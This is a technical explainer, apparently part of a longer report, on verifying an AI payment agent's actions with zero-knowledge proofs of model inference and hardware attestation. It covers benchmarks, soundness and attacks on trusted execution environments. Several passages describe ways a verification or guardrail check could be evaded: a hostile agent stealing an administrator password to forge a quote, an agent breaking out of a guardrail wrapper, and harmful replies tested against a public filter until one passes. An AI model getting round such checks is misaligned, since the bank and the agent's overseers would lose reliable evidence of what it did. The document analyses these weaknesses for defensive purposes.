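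Some operations, such as the exponential function inside a language model, would need a great many equations. For these, the prover and verifier fix in advance a table of all valid pairs of inputs and outputs (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). The prover then proves that every pair in the computation appears in the table.

The return to 0 at `p` can also hide errors. Fast provers use primes of about 31 bits, commonly 2,130,706,433, because they fit into one machine word. If a program added up payments in cents in this field without limiting the size of the total, 21,307,064.33 euros would count as zero. The circuit therefore has to bound every intermediate value so that none can reach `p` unnoticed.

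### From constraints to a short proof

The company could send the bank its whole witness, but this would reveal the invoices and leave the bank to redo all the arithmetic. A short proof replaces the witness with a commitment to it and a few random tests.

The tests work because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. Many provers for large models use the sumcheck protocol, which tests a claimed sum. Suppose an invoice has four lines, for 12, 8, 20 and 8 thousand euros, and the company claims they add up to 48 thousand. The prover treats the amounts, in thousands, as the values of a polynomial `g(x, y)` at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), where `g` is linear in each variable, and commits to `g`.

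| Step | Prover's polynomial | Bank's check | Random choice | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | `s1(X) = g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 20 + 8X` | `s1(0) + s1(1) = 48` | `X = 5` | `s1(5) = 60` |
| Round 2 | `s2(Y) = g(5,Y) = 52 - 44Y` | `s2(0) + s2(1) = 60` | `Y = 3` | `s2(3) = -80` |
| Opening | | The committed `g` has the value −80 at (5,3) | | |

If the prover claimed a total of 12 instead, it would have to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. That polynomial and the true one are different straight lines, so they agree at no more than one point. A random `X` from a large field is almost certainly not that point, so the prover enters round 2 with a false claim and fails at the opening.

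This saves nothing with four numbers, but each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a proof system for language models, states that a false claim survives `n` rounds with probability at most `nd/|F|`, where `d` is the degree of the polynomials and `|F|` is the size of the field. For 30 rounds, degree 3 and challenges from a field of about 2^124 elements, this is about 2^−117. The challenges have to come from this larger field because a 31-bit field would leave the prover a realistic chance of getting a false claim accepted.

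In practice the prover computes each challenge itself, rather than receiving it from the bank, by hashing everything it has produced so far. This is called the Fiat–Shamir transform, and it lets the agent deliver the finished proof as an ordinary file. However, a dishonest prover can now make as many attempts as it likes on its own machine, so a one-in-a-million chance of a false proof passing would be too high.

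### Soundness and zero knowledge

A proof system is sound if a prover with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Solberg puts the error of Sable's interactive proof at 2^−103. A puzzle that the prover has to solve anew for each attempt contributes 30 of these 103 bits. A prover that makes 2^60 hash computations would have at most a 2^−43 chance of success.

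For the invoice check, the circuit also has to verify that the total `v` comes from a real invoice, for example by checking a signature from the supplier or the invoice database. Soundness guarantees only that some `v` satisfies the two-rule circuit by equalling the payment `a`, and such a number exists for any payment. Knowledge soundness, a stronger property, means that whoever made the proof must have had a witness, but the company can still choose `v` to equal `a`. Verifying that `v` comes from a real invoice takes far more constraints than the 18 above.

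A proof is zero-knowledge if the bank could have produced something indistinguishable from it without the witness, knowing only that the statement is true. The bank therefore learns nothing about the witness from the proof except that the statement is true. It still sees the public values, so a "pass" for 48,000 euros tells it that the company has an invoice for that amount.

Zero knowledge is a separate property from soundness, and some systems have only one of them. Sable's proofs are sound but can leak the witness. Even a zkVM can leak it, because some zkVMs hide the witness only in an optional final step.

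### Groth16, hash-based proofs and zkVMs

Groth16 has the smallest proofs of the common systems. Each proof consists of three points on an elliptic curve, which compress to 128 bytes on one widely used curve, however large the program is. To check a proof, the bank computes a few pairings and one multiplication for each public value.

This kind of proof needs a separate setup for each circuit. Somebody chooses secret random numbers, computes the proving and verification keys from them, and then has to destroy the numbers, because anyone who keeps them can forge a proof of any statement about that circuit. Usually several people contribute in turn, and the setup is safe if at least one of them destroys their share. A bank should not accept a setup that the company ran alone. If the bank contributes a share and destroys it, it doesn't have to trust anyone else to have done the same.

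Hash-based systems don't need a setup that produces secrets someone must destroy. The prover encodes the witness with an error-correcting code, which spreads any false value over many positions, and builds a Merkle tree over the result. The verifier then checks a random selection of positions. These proofs are much larger, typically tens or hundreds of kilobytes for a modest program and many megabytes for a language model. Xia and colleagues describe such systems as plausibly secure against quantum computers, which could break the elliptic-curve cryptography that Groth16 relies on.

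A zkVM applies one of these systems to a processor. Its designers write a single circuit for the processor's instructions, such as adding two numbers or reading from memory, and the prover shows that every step of a run followed the circuit's rules. The company compiles its existing program, and the hash of the compiled code goes into the statement. Many zkVMs make a hash-based proof, then use Groth16 to prove that this proof is valid. The bank receives only the small Groth16 proof, but it also depends on Groth16's setup.

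| | Groth16 | Hash-based | zkVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret setup | For each circuit | None | None, or once for the outer proof |
| Proof size | 128 bytes | Tens of kilobytes to many megabytes | As for the system inside it |
| Time to check | About a millisecond | Milliseconds to tens of seconds | As for the system inside it |
| New version of the policy | New circuit, setup and key | New circuit and key | New program hash |

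Some proof systems combine elliptic curves with an open setup. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) applies one such system to parts of language models and shows that a short proof can still be slow to check. As the circuit for one component grew from about 16,000 rows to 4 million, its proof stayed between 5 and 6 kilobytes, but the time to check it rose from 13 milliseconds to 3.4 seconds.

The last row of the table probably matters most for a company that changes its payment rules every week, although somebody has to read each new program even with a zkVM.

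### What a policy check costs

The 531-constraint prototype of Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández takes about a third of a second to prove, but it is too small to be a useful guide to proving times for a realistic invoice check, which has to verify a signature and compute several hashes.

A better guide is a circuit in NanoZK with 131,072 rows. Without a GPU, it takes about 6.3 seconds to prove and 22 milliseconds to check, and the proof is about 3.6 kilobytes. A policy with a few SHA-256 hashes would be about this size, since each hash takes roughly 25,000 constraints. The comparison is loose because a row can contain more or less work than a constraint, but it suggests that a substantial policy check fits easily into the 55 seconds the time budget allows.

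The circuit can also avoid hashing the payment. The bank already knows the amount, currency and accounts, so the statement can include them as public values, which the bank fills in from the payment it is about to make. This binds the proof to the payment as firmly as an action digest does. The circuit then needs to hash only the private invoices.

Even a large invoice file would not take long to hash within the proof. Solberg built a circuit for BLAKE3, a fast modern hash function, and measured 0.33 seconds on a GPU for 262,144 applications of its basic step. A file of 10,000 invoices of 1,024 bytes each needs 160,000 applications. The measurement excludes a final step that the circuit would share with the rest of the proof.

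In a zkVM, proving time depends on how many instructions the program executes. If a zkVM could prove a million instructions a second (a round figure for illustration), a matching program that executes 20 million would take 20 seconds to prove. If most of that time went into searching the 10,000 invoices, the company could give the program only the relevant invoice and a Merkle path showing that it belongs to the file. The program would then verify about 14 hashes instead of reading every invoice.

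By the same arithmetic, proving a whole agent run in a zkVM, as Lin and colleagues plan, is impractical if the run includes a large language model. A model with 32.5 billion parameters performs about 65 billion additions and multiplications for each text token (a piece of a word, unrelated to the agent's signed token). At a million instructions a second, proving one text token would take at least 18 hours. The zkVM can prove the agent's ordinary code, but a model needs a prover designed for it.

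### How proofs reached large models

Krishnan and colleagues, in their draft for the SPICE group, put the limit for cryptographic proofs at models of about 100 million parameters. This limit was already out of date when they submitted that version in 2026, because zkLLM, a 2024 system, had proved a run of a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof took 803 seconds on one GPU for a prompt of 2,048 text tokens, which is too long for a 300-second window.

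Two systems have since overtaken zkLLM, Solberg's Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, both from November 2026. Solberg finds Sable 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and text token on a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Part of the speedup comes from a newer GPU with 3.5 times as many processing cores. Unlike Sable, zkLLM hides the model's weights, and Xia and colleagues list zkLLM's proofs at under 200 kilobytes.

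Most of the remaining gain comes from specialisation. Language models consist largely of matrix products, and the sumcheck protocol suits these because each entry of a product is a sum. Sable also uses small numbers that GPUs handle quickly. The complete witness for a long text doesn't fit in memory, so the prover works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes values instead of storing them.

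### Sable on a 32-billion-parameter model

Solberg tested Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, using one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 server GPU. Each text consisted of a long prompt and 16 generated text tokens.

| Workload | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text of 4,096 text tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Four texts of 4,096 | 253.1 s | 239.0 MiB | 26.8 s |
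| One text of 16,384 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |

The checking times are for one processor core and no GPU. At public rental prices, the first proof costs 6.4 cents. Making it takes about 50 times as long as running the model with Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as running it with a standard fast engine. These times assume an already warmed-up machine. On a new machine, making a proof took about 25 minutes the first time, mostly because the software had to compile itself for the GPU.

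The statement contains a commitment to the weights, the prompt, the reply, the sampling settings and a nonce from the client. The random seed is a hash that includes the nonce, so the prover can't choose the seed freely. But it can refuse to answer until a new nonce yields a convenient seed, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

The statement also includes the rule for when a reply ends. Otherwise a server could cut off the reply "pay 48,000 euros if the supplier confirms by phone" after "euros" and present a valid proof of the shorter reply.

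If the model always picks its most likely text token, the nonce doesn't affect the reply. Solberg notes that a server could then store the proof for a repeated prompt and send it again. Solberg calls this harmless, which is true for someone who only wants the right answer, but it could mislead a bank that relies on the nonce to date the evidence. Before using Sable in this mode, the bank should test it with a changed nonce, as it would with Groth16.

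Without zero knowledge, Sable is suitable only for open models. Each proof reveals some of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs are enough to recover all of them. One GPU could produce that many in roughly 20 days. The bank also has to receive the full prompt, which might contain a private email or the invoices. Solberg therefore describes the current version as a tool for auditors and plans to add a layer that would shrink the proof and hide the data.

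### The accuracy lost to integers

Language models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which computers round after each step. The result depends on the order of the steps, which can vary with the hardware and how many requests the server handles at once. A proof needs a function that always gives the same result for the same input. Solberg therefore replaced the model with a version that uses only integers and a fixed rounding rule at every step.

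This version is somewhat worse. The table compares it with the original and with FP8, a common 8-bit format. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Measure | Original | FP8 | Sable's integer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in perplexity | | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| Same most likely text token as the original | | 95.5% | 86.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 83.2% | 83.0% | 81.8% |
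| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.6% | 88.4% | 88.0% |

A drop of 1.4 points on exam questions is tolerable for many purposes. The lower agreement on individual text tokens is a bigger problem, because a different choice early in a reply changes what follows. The integer version of Qwen3-32B, a newer model, began 527 of 1,319 mathematics answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. A company that has tested its payment agent with the original model should test it again with the integer version.

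Solberg traced about a third of the loss on Qwen2.5-32B to the 8-bit numbers the model uses to compare words. Wider numbers would recover that third but add an estimated 30 to 68 percent to the proving time.

### FlashProve on a 400-billion-parameter model

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested it on a much larger model, Meta's open Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its parameters, about 17 billion, for each text token. Before its first proof, the prover spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests.

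According to Solberg, FlashProve processes about 111 text tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Unlike Sable, it hides the weights, and each proof is only about 18.8 megabytes. However, Help Net Security reports that it takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as an ordinary engine.

FlashProve handles windows of 1,024 text tokens, or perhaps 750 English words. By default, a proof shows only that the server returned the model's most likely next text token after the window. An optional mode checks every text token of a reply against a looser criterion. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the server cuts short still passes.

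The default mode is a poor fit for a payment order, which has dozens of text tokens, but it suits a safety filter better. Suppose the company asks the model whether the supplier's email contains planted instructions, and the model must answer with the single word "clean" or "suspicious". One checked text token can then cover the whole verdict, provided that the email and the question fit into the window. The bank would still have to see the email, because the verifier needs the prompt.

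### Why 111 text tokens a second can still be too slow

The figure of 111 text tokens a second describes throughput, the total work that the machine completes in a given time. A payment depends on latency, the time from its own request to its own proof. FlashProve reaches its throughput by proving 24 windows together:

```
24 windows * 1,024 text tokens = 24,576 text tokens
24,576 / 111 per second        = about 221 seconds
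```

All 24 requests wait until the batch is finished. For a single request, *Maverick* (2026), which presents a rival system for checking model runs, cites a time of 58.8 seconds to prove one text token after a 1,024-token prompt. At that rate, 24 separate proofs would take about 1,411 seconds. The batch takes less than a sixth of that time, but each request in it waits almost four times as long as a request proved alone.

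The table includes the time for the other steps, so that each system's total can be compared with the bank's 300-second window. Each total includes 14 seconds for delivering the challenge and making the payment, as in the earlier time budget, and the time to send the proof at an assumed 100 megabits a second.

| Workload | Prove | Send | Check | Total | Within 300 s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, one text of 4,096 | 92.5 s | 11.3 s | 18.8 s | 137 s | Yes |
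| Sable, four texts of 4,096 | 253.1 s | 20.0 s | 26.8 s | 314 s | No |
| Sable, one text of 16,384 | 397.5 s | 29.0 s | 40.2 s | 481 s | No |
| FlashProve, one window | 58.8 s | 1.5 s | 21 s | 95 s | Yes |
| FlashProve, 24 windows | 221.4 s | 1.5 s | 21 s | 258 s | Yes, if all arrive together |

The totals exclude the time to run the model, which adds 2 to 10 seconds for Sable. Proving four texts in one Sable proof takes 253 seconds, which is within the limit, but sending and checking the large proof takes the total over it.

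The FlashProve batch finishes 42 seconds before the deadline. If requests arrive slowly and the first waits a minute for the batch to fill, its evidence will be too old. A request that arrives just after a batch has started may wait 221 seconds before its own proof begins, and will also miss the deadline. Batches therefore suit a company that makes many payments at set times. For occasional payments, the company should prove each request separately. It could then complete four proofs in a row within the window with FlashProve, or two with Sable.

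Attestable, a company that launched in August 2026, makes stronger claims with less evidence. It reports 53 text tokens a second for a single request to a 31-billion-parameter model, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. At that rate, 4,096 text tokens would take 77 seconds. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results. Attestable has not published its code, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), so a bank can't check what the proofs establish.

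*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove replies from ordinary servers with their usual number formats and random sampling, which would remove the main drawback of both larger systems. But Song is a single independent researcher whose preprint nobody has reviewed, and there is still no proof that the fastest version hides its data. One reported proof, for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds.

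### What can go wrong behind a valid proof

All these systems rest on unproven assumptions. Groth16 assumes that certain problems on elliptic curves are hard to solve, and hash-based systems assume that it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash. Their security analyses also treat the hash function as perfectly random. Cryptographers have studied these assumptions for a long time, so a bank has more reason to worry about errors in the circuits.

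A missing constraint is hard to notice because honest proofs still pass without it. During Sable's development, the constraints in some places allowed numbers to pass `p` and wrap around to 0, so a false calculation could satisfy them. Solberg closed these gaps by adding two range checks to each layer. Together with another small change, the checks enlarged the proof by only 0.7 MiB.

The tests for Sable show how serious such an error can be. Solberg forged several calculations of this kind and confirmed that the verifier rejects them. One forgery changed every text token that a small test model generated, and the verifier would have accepted it if a single constraint had been slightly looser.

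Computer-checked mathematics can rule out some of these errors. FlashProve's designers stated and proved its security properties in Lean, and also wrote a slow Lean verifier that accepts only the statements those proofs cover. The fast verifier, written in C++, has no such guarantee, though it agreed with the slow one on every test. Help Net Security reports that the team also does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. A bank could use the fast verifier for most payments and also run the slow one for the largest, if time allows.

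Similar work has begun on the parts a policy circuit needs. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) describes a Lean library, GordieHowe, with computer-checked proofs for a program that verifies ML-DSA signatures, which are designed to resist quantum computers. An invoice check would need a component like this to confirm that an invoice is genuine. The paper's own result covers Merkle trees of any depth, but it treats the hash function inside them as a black box and applies only to the version of the GKR protocol with live challenges.

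Even if the circuit is flawless, a proof is useless if the bank checks it against the wrong verification key. A prover that supplies the key could choose one for a program that always returns "pass". In Sable, two values serve as the key, a commitment to the weights and a hash of the other constants, such as the lookup tables. Solberg insists that neither may come from the server. For an open model, the bank can compute both values once from the published files and store them. For a closed model, the bank has to rely on the developer or an auditor to confirm which model the commitment represents.

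The bank also has to convert the prompt into text tokens itself and insist on seeing all of it. Otherwise, the server could run the right model but add hidden instructions before the prompt.

Finally, the model in the proof may not be the one the agent used. The company could run its agent on the ordinary floating-point model and then make the proof with the integer version. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test of 192 replies from an ordinary engine, none of which matched the most likely choices of FlashProve's integer model at every position. This is unsurprising given that Solberg cites a disagreement of 6.8 percent of positions on one set of texts. At that rate, if the positions were independent, a reply of 100 text tokens would match completely less than once in a thousand times.

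So a match can fail even when the company hasn't swapped the model, and a valid proof doesn't show which version wrote the reply the agent acted on. The bank doesn't need to know which version wrote it if the bank takes the payment details from the reply in the proved statement and refuses any payment that differs from them. The company then has to run its agent on the integer version, or at least make only payments that match that version's reply.

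## Hardware attestation

Proving one run of a large model takes a minute or more, and the proof can exceed a hundred megabytes. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can sign a report on the software it loaded, called a quote, in about a tenth of a second, and the quote is only a few kilobytes. However, the bank can't use the quote to check the calculation itself, so it has to trust the processor's manufacturer, the code inside the TEE and everyone who can physically reach the machine.

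### From the loaded program to the signed quote

Suppose the company runs its matching program in a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system that the processor isolates from the rest of the server. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. For the supplier payment, the steps are as follows:

1. The server loads the virtual machine. The TEE hashes its initial contents, and this hash is the measurement.
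2. The agent passes in the payment and the bank's nonce. The program matches the payment against the invoices and returns "pass".
3. The program hashes the nonce, the action digest and the result together. It asks the TEE for a quote with this hash in a field reserved for the program's own data.
4. The TEE adds the measurement and the version of its firmware (the low-level software that the manufacturer supplies). It signs everything with a key that should never leave the hardware.
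5. The agent sends the quote and the result to the bank.

The IETF's attestation architecture, RFC 9334, defines a role for each party:

| Role | Task | In the supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The company's server |
| Endorser | Vouches that the device can sign honestly | Intel or AMD |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The developer of the matching program |
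| Verifier | Judges the evidence | The bank, or a checking service |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the verdict | The bank |

The architecture also describes two models for routing the evidence. In the background-check model, the company sends the quote to the bank, which checks it or forwards it to a verifier. In the passport model, the company sends the quote to the verifier and gives the bank only the verifier's signed verdict. The bank's challenge uses the background-check model, while a macaroon discharge works like the passport model.

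### What the bank checks

Krishnan and colleagues list the checks for a quote in an expired individual draft for the SPICE group. The checks cover the hashes of the input and output but not a nonce, and they use a time in the log entry to date the evidence. The table adapts these checks to the supplier payment and adds one for the nonce.

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The certificate chain leads to the manufacturer's root certificate | Ordinary software that imitates a TEE |
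| The manufacturer has not revoked the certificate | A key that the manufacturer knows to be compromised |
| The signature matches the quote | A quote that someone altered on the way |
| The firmware is at the current level | A machine with a flaw that the manufacturer has already fixed |
| The measurement is on the bank's list | Another program, or an old version |
| The program's data field matches the nonce, action digest and result | A quote from another run or another payment |

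The bank should also refuse any quote that shows the virtual machine in debug mode, because the operator can then read its memory.

The measurement can cover less than the bank expects. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that the launch measurement of a confidential virtual machine covers only its initial state. If the company's machine starts first and then downloads the matching rules, the measurement is the same for version 11 and version 12. The company can fix this by building the rules into the machine's image. Alternatively, Linux can log a hash of each file it opens, and the bank can check this log as well as the measurement. A protected register exposes any later change to the log.

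The same problem arises with a language model whose weights load after the server starts. Imamura proposes that the measured server software hash the weights and include that hash in the evidence. The bank can believe the hash because it has already checked the software that computed it.

The processor's quote covers only the virtual machine, so a model running on a GPU also needs a report from the GPU. The bank has to check both and confirm that they come from the same server.

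### Tying each result to the quote

A quote with the right measurement shows that the TEE loaded the matching program. The program may still have sat idle, or run on an invoice for 12 euros. To show more, the program's own code has to put each result into the data field:

```
check(payment, invoices, nonce):
    result = match(payment, invoices)
    d      = Hash(nonce, Hash(payment), result)
    return result, quote(d)
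```

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works. The bank knows the public code that the measurement identifies, and that code requests a quote only for a result it has just computed. A quote with this measurement and this `d` must therefore come from running that code on this payment and getting this result.

The reasoning fails if anything else inside the TEE can request a quote. Suppose the company's virtual machine also contains a remote login for its administrators. An administrator, or an agent that has stolen the administrator's password, could log in and request a quote for the hash of "pass" and the bank's nonce. The measurement would still be correct because the login was part of the image from the start. The bank therefore needs someone to read the whole image, not only the matching program.

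A program can also create a signing key pair when it starts, put the public key in one quote, and sign every later result with the private key. The program then doesn't need a new quote for each payment, but each signed result must include the bank's nonce because the quote may be weeks old.

Tying a quote to a network connection has proved harder than tying it to data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, a kind of encrypted connection in which the client checks the server's quote. An attacker could divert the connection so the client checked a legitimate server but encrypted its data for a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of binding the quote to the connection, and none prevented the attack. A company that sends its invoices to a remote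 checking service could therefore reveal them to an attacker. The bank's quote covers the payment and the result, so it doesn't matter which connection delivers it.

A valid quote, like a cryptographic proof, doesn't by itself show that the invoices are genuine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) treats the origin of the input as a separate question, called data integrity. The matching program could fetch the invoices itself over an encrypted connection to the accounting system, but the bank would then rely on that system too.

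### A safety filter in an enclave

Jin and colleagues built a working example for safety filters, which they call guardrails. They consider a developer who advertises a filter for an agent but skips or alters it. A public wrapper program contains the filter and passes every message to and from the agent. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper afterwards, so the measurement covers the wrapper and filter but reveals nothing about the agent. For each reply, the wrapper puts a hash of the user's message and the reply into a new quote.

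They tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running in an AWS Nitro enclave, which is an isolated environment on Amazon's cloud servers. Nitro relies on Amazon's hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines, so the chain of trust depends on Amazon instead of the chip manufacturer.

The guardrail's wrapper ran in the enclave, but the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and the filter model that judged whether a text was safe, Llama Guard 3, ran on outside servers. The attestation quote shows that the wrapper sent the text to a particular address and acted on the answer, but not which model gave that answer. A user therefore has to trust the company that hosts the filter model.

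| Step | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter (Llama Guard 3) | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Agent's reply, safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Fact checker (Loki) | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Agent's reply, fact test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |
| Producing the quote | | 98 ms | |
| Checking the quote | | 5 ms | |

Jin and colleagues attribute the increases to encryption and to the network proxies that an enclave needs. The percentages are rough because the times varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,663 ms against the average of 2,828 ms. The server cost 19.2 US cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a typical server that could run the agent without a TEE. That is about 140 dollars a month instead of 8, which a company that makes 48,000-euro payments can easily afford.

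Jin and colleagues also simulated tampering. The checks caught a changed line of filter code in all 10 trials, a changed byte in the quote in all 100, and a changed reply in all 100. Hashes and signatures should catch these changes, so the tests mainly show that the software was implemented correctly. They don't show whether a hostile agent could break out of the wrapper. The researchers acknowledge that risk and suggest that developers load only prompts, not executable code, into the enclave.

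In the safety test, the filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 54 percent of the unsafe texts, so about 46 percent would pass with a valid quote. Of the texts it flagged, 41 percent were safe. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can also test harmful replies against it until one gets through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers against advertising the system as proof of safety.

### What confidential computing costs

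*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most detailed recent measurements for large models. It compares the same workloads run with and without Intel TDX and Nvidia's confidential mode on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
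| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| One GPU, standard software in an unfavourable setting | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPU calculates at full speed, and the slowdown comes from communication. Each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because the processor has to encrypt it, and a model needs many commands for every text token. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, the confidential version took 2.41 times as long as the ordinary one. Asad and Grunseid reduced the ratio to 1.04 by combining the commands into one. Traffic between GPUs adds further overhead, which explains the figures for training. *πCreds* (2026), a proposal for TEE-issued credentials, also attributes most of the overhead to transfers between processor and GPU.

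Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they also publish the unfavourable ones. They did not measure start-up time or the time to produce a quote. The nearest guide to quote time is the 98 ms that Jin and colleagues measured on a different platform. Their 25 to 38 percent is the nearest guide for a program without a GPU, but it includes calls to outside servers, so a matching program that works on local files would probably lose less.

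Even the unfavourable figures for TEEs are far lower than those for cryptographic proofs. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times the GPU time of an ordinary engine, while a well-configured TEE needs 1.03 times. Krishnan and colleagues put an attestation quote at about 2 kilobytes for Intel TDX and 4 for an Nvidia GPU, so sending it takes no noticeable time.

With hardware attestation, the whole supplier payment sequence takes about 20 seconds instead of 130 if the program runs in one second and delivery and payment take as long as before. There is also no queue for the proving machine. The bank could cut its window from 300 seconds to perhaps 30, which leaves much less time for an invoice to change.

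### Who vouches for a private program

If the matching program is public, the bank can build it from the source code and compute the measurement itself, provided the build always gives the same result. A company may want to keep its program private, for example because it contains rules for spotting fraud. The bank then receives only a hash from the company. It can confirm that a program with that hash is running, but not whether the program does the matching or is a stub that always returns "pass".

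Imamura proposes to run two public programs inside TEEs, a builder and an auditor. The company gives both of them its private source code, and each produces a quote that serves as a certificate:

```
Build certificate:  h_S, h_conf, m_B
Audit certificate:  h_S, h_conf, h_aux, audit settings, verdict
```

Here `h_S` is the hash of the source code, `h_conf` the hash of the build settings, `m_B` the measurement of the finished program, and `h_aux` the hash of any private material the audit uses. The bank checks that both certificates have the same `h_S` and `h_conf`, and that `m_B` equals the measurement in the quote for the payment. It then knows, without seeing the code or the program, that the program that handled the payment came from source code with this verdict.

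The verdict's value depends on the audit. A fuzzer, which feeds a program random inputs, can show only that it found no failure in the time it ran. A scanner for insecure code would not detect that a programmer had applied the 25,000-euro approval limit to each line of an invoice instead of to the total. A formal proof could catch that mistake. The company would write a proof that its program requires two approvals for every payment above 25,000 euros, and the auditor would check the proof inside the TEE, so the bank could read the theorem without seeing the proof.

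The company also chooses which certificates to present, so it could run 20 audits and show the bank only the 3 that went well. Imamura therefore advises relying parties to specify the audits they require. The builder and the auditor must also be open to inspection, since a corrupt builder could insert a back door into clean source code. Libraries that the program loads at run time need separate checks, because neither certificate covers them.

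The certificates describe code rather than a payment, so they need no nonce, and the company can reuse them for every payment until the code changes. If the manufacturer revokes the firmware that produced them, the company has to rerun the build and the audit.

So far Imamura, who works for a confidential-computing company, has implemented only a small part of this. The prototype checks the syntax of a Python script, runs the security scanner Bandit on it inside an Intel SGX enclave, and produces a valid quote for the result. It has no builder, and its data field leaves out the audit settings. A related design, *PAL*M* (2026), attests properties of large generative models, whose weights companies often want to keep private, on Intel TDX and Nvidia H100 GPUs.

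### Trust in the manufacturer

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEEs as separating three jobs: running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. In the supplier payment, the company runs the chip and controls the data, while Intel or AMD secures the chip. A manufacturer's employee with access to its root key could certify a false signing key, and none of the checks on the bank's list would reveal it.

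A more ordinary danger is a flaw that the manufacturer has yet to fix. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a team at ETH Zurich found a way to forge AMD attestation reports that worked every time and didn't require physical access to the server. The team told AMD in August 2025 and published in April 2026, and AMD has issued firmware updates. A bank that checks the firmware level can now refuse servers without the update, but the same check would have accepted vulnerable servers before the update existed.

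The firmware check can become unreliable. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The chip uses this secret to derive its signing key for each firmware version. Anyone with the secret can sign a quote that shows the latest firmware, whatever the machine runs. A bank could respond by refusing quotes from that generation of processors.

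### When the prover owns the machine

Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge hardware attacks but set them aside because these attacks "require physical access and are outside the typical threat model". But neither of the two AMD attacks needed physical access.

When researchers published a physical attack called TEE.fail in October 2025, Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope. AMD said the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and added that it plans no mitigations. Both companies design the targeted processors for data centres where the operator keeps intruders away from the machines.

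In the supplier payment, however, the bank may want evidence about the operator itself. If the company keeps the server in its own building, it is both the prover and the owner of the machine. The IETF's architecture, which treats this case more carefully than the SPICE draft does, warns that physical possession of a device makes several attacks possible, so a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not one that somebody else owns.

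In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in practice. Many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. Blockchain networks often let anyone join with their own machine if it presents a valid quote. Allen and colleagues report that trusted computing now helps to build nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchain networks.

Such attacks have also become cheap. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000, while an earlier estimate they cite was $170,000. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) reported a different attack that used $159 worth of parts. The table compares both attacks with the software attack from ETH Zurich.

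| Attack | Access needed | What the operator could then claim | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical | Any program and any result, on Intel SGX and TDX | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| DDRop | Control of the server's software and one brief visit | On Intel TDX, that the operator's own virtual machine is a trusted one | Intel and AMD: outside their threat models |
| Fabricked | Control of the server's start-up software | On AMD SEV-SNP, that an altered machine image is the original | AMD: firmware updates |

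SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* is the source for the replies to DDRop. It also reports that the attack has a more limited effect on AMD's technology and that no simple software patch is possible.

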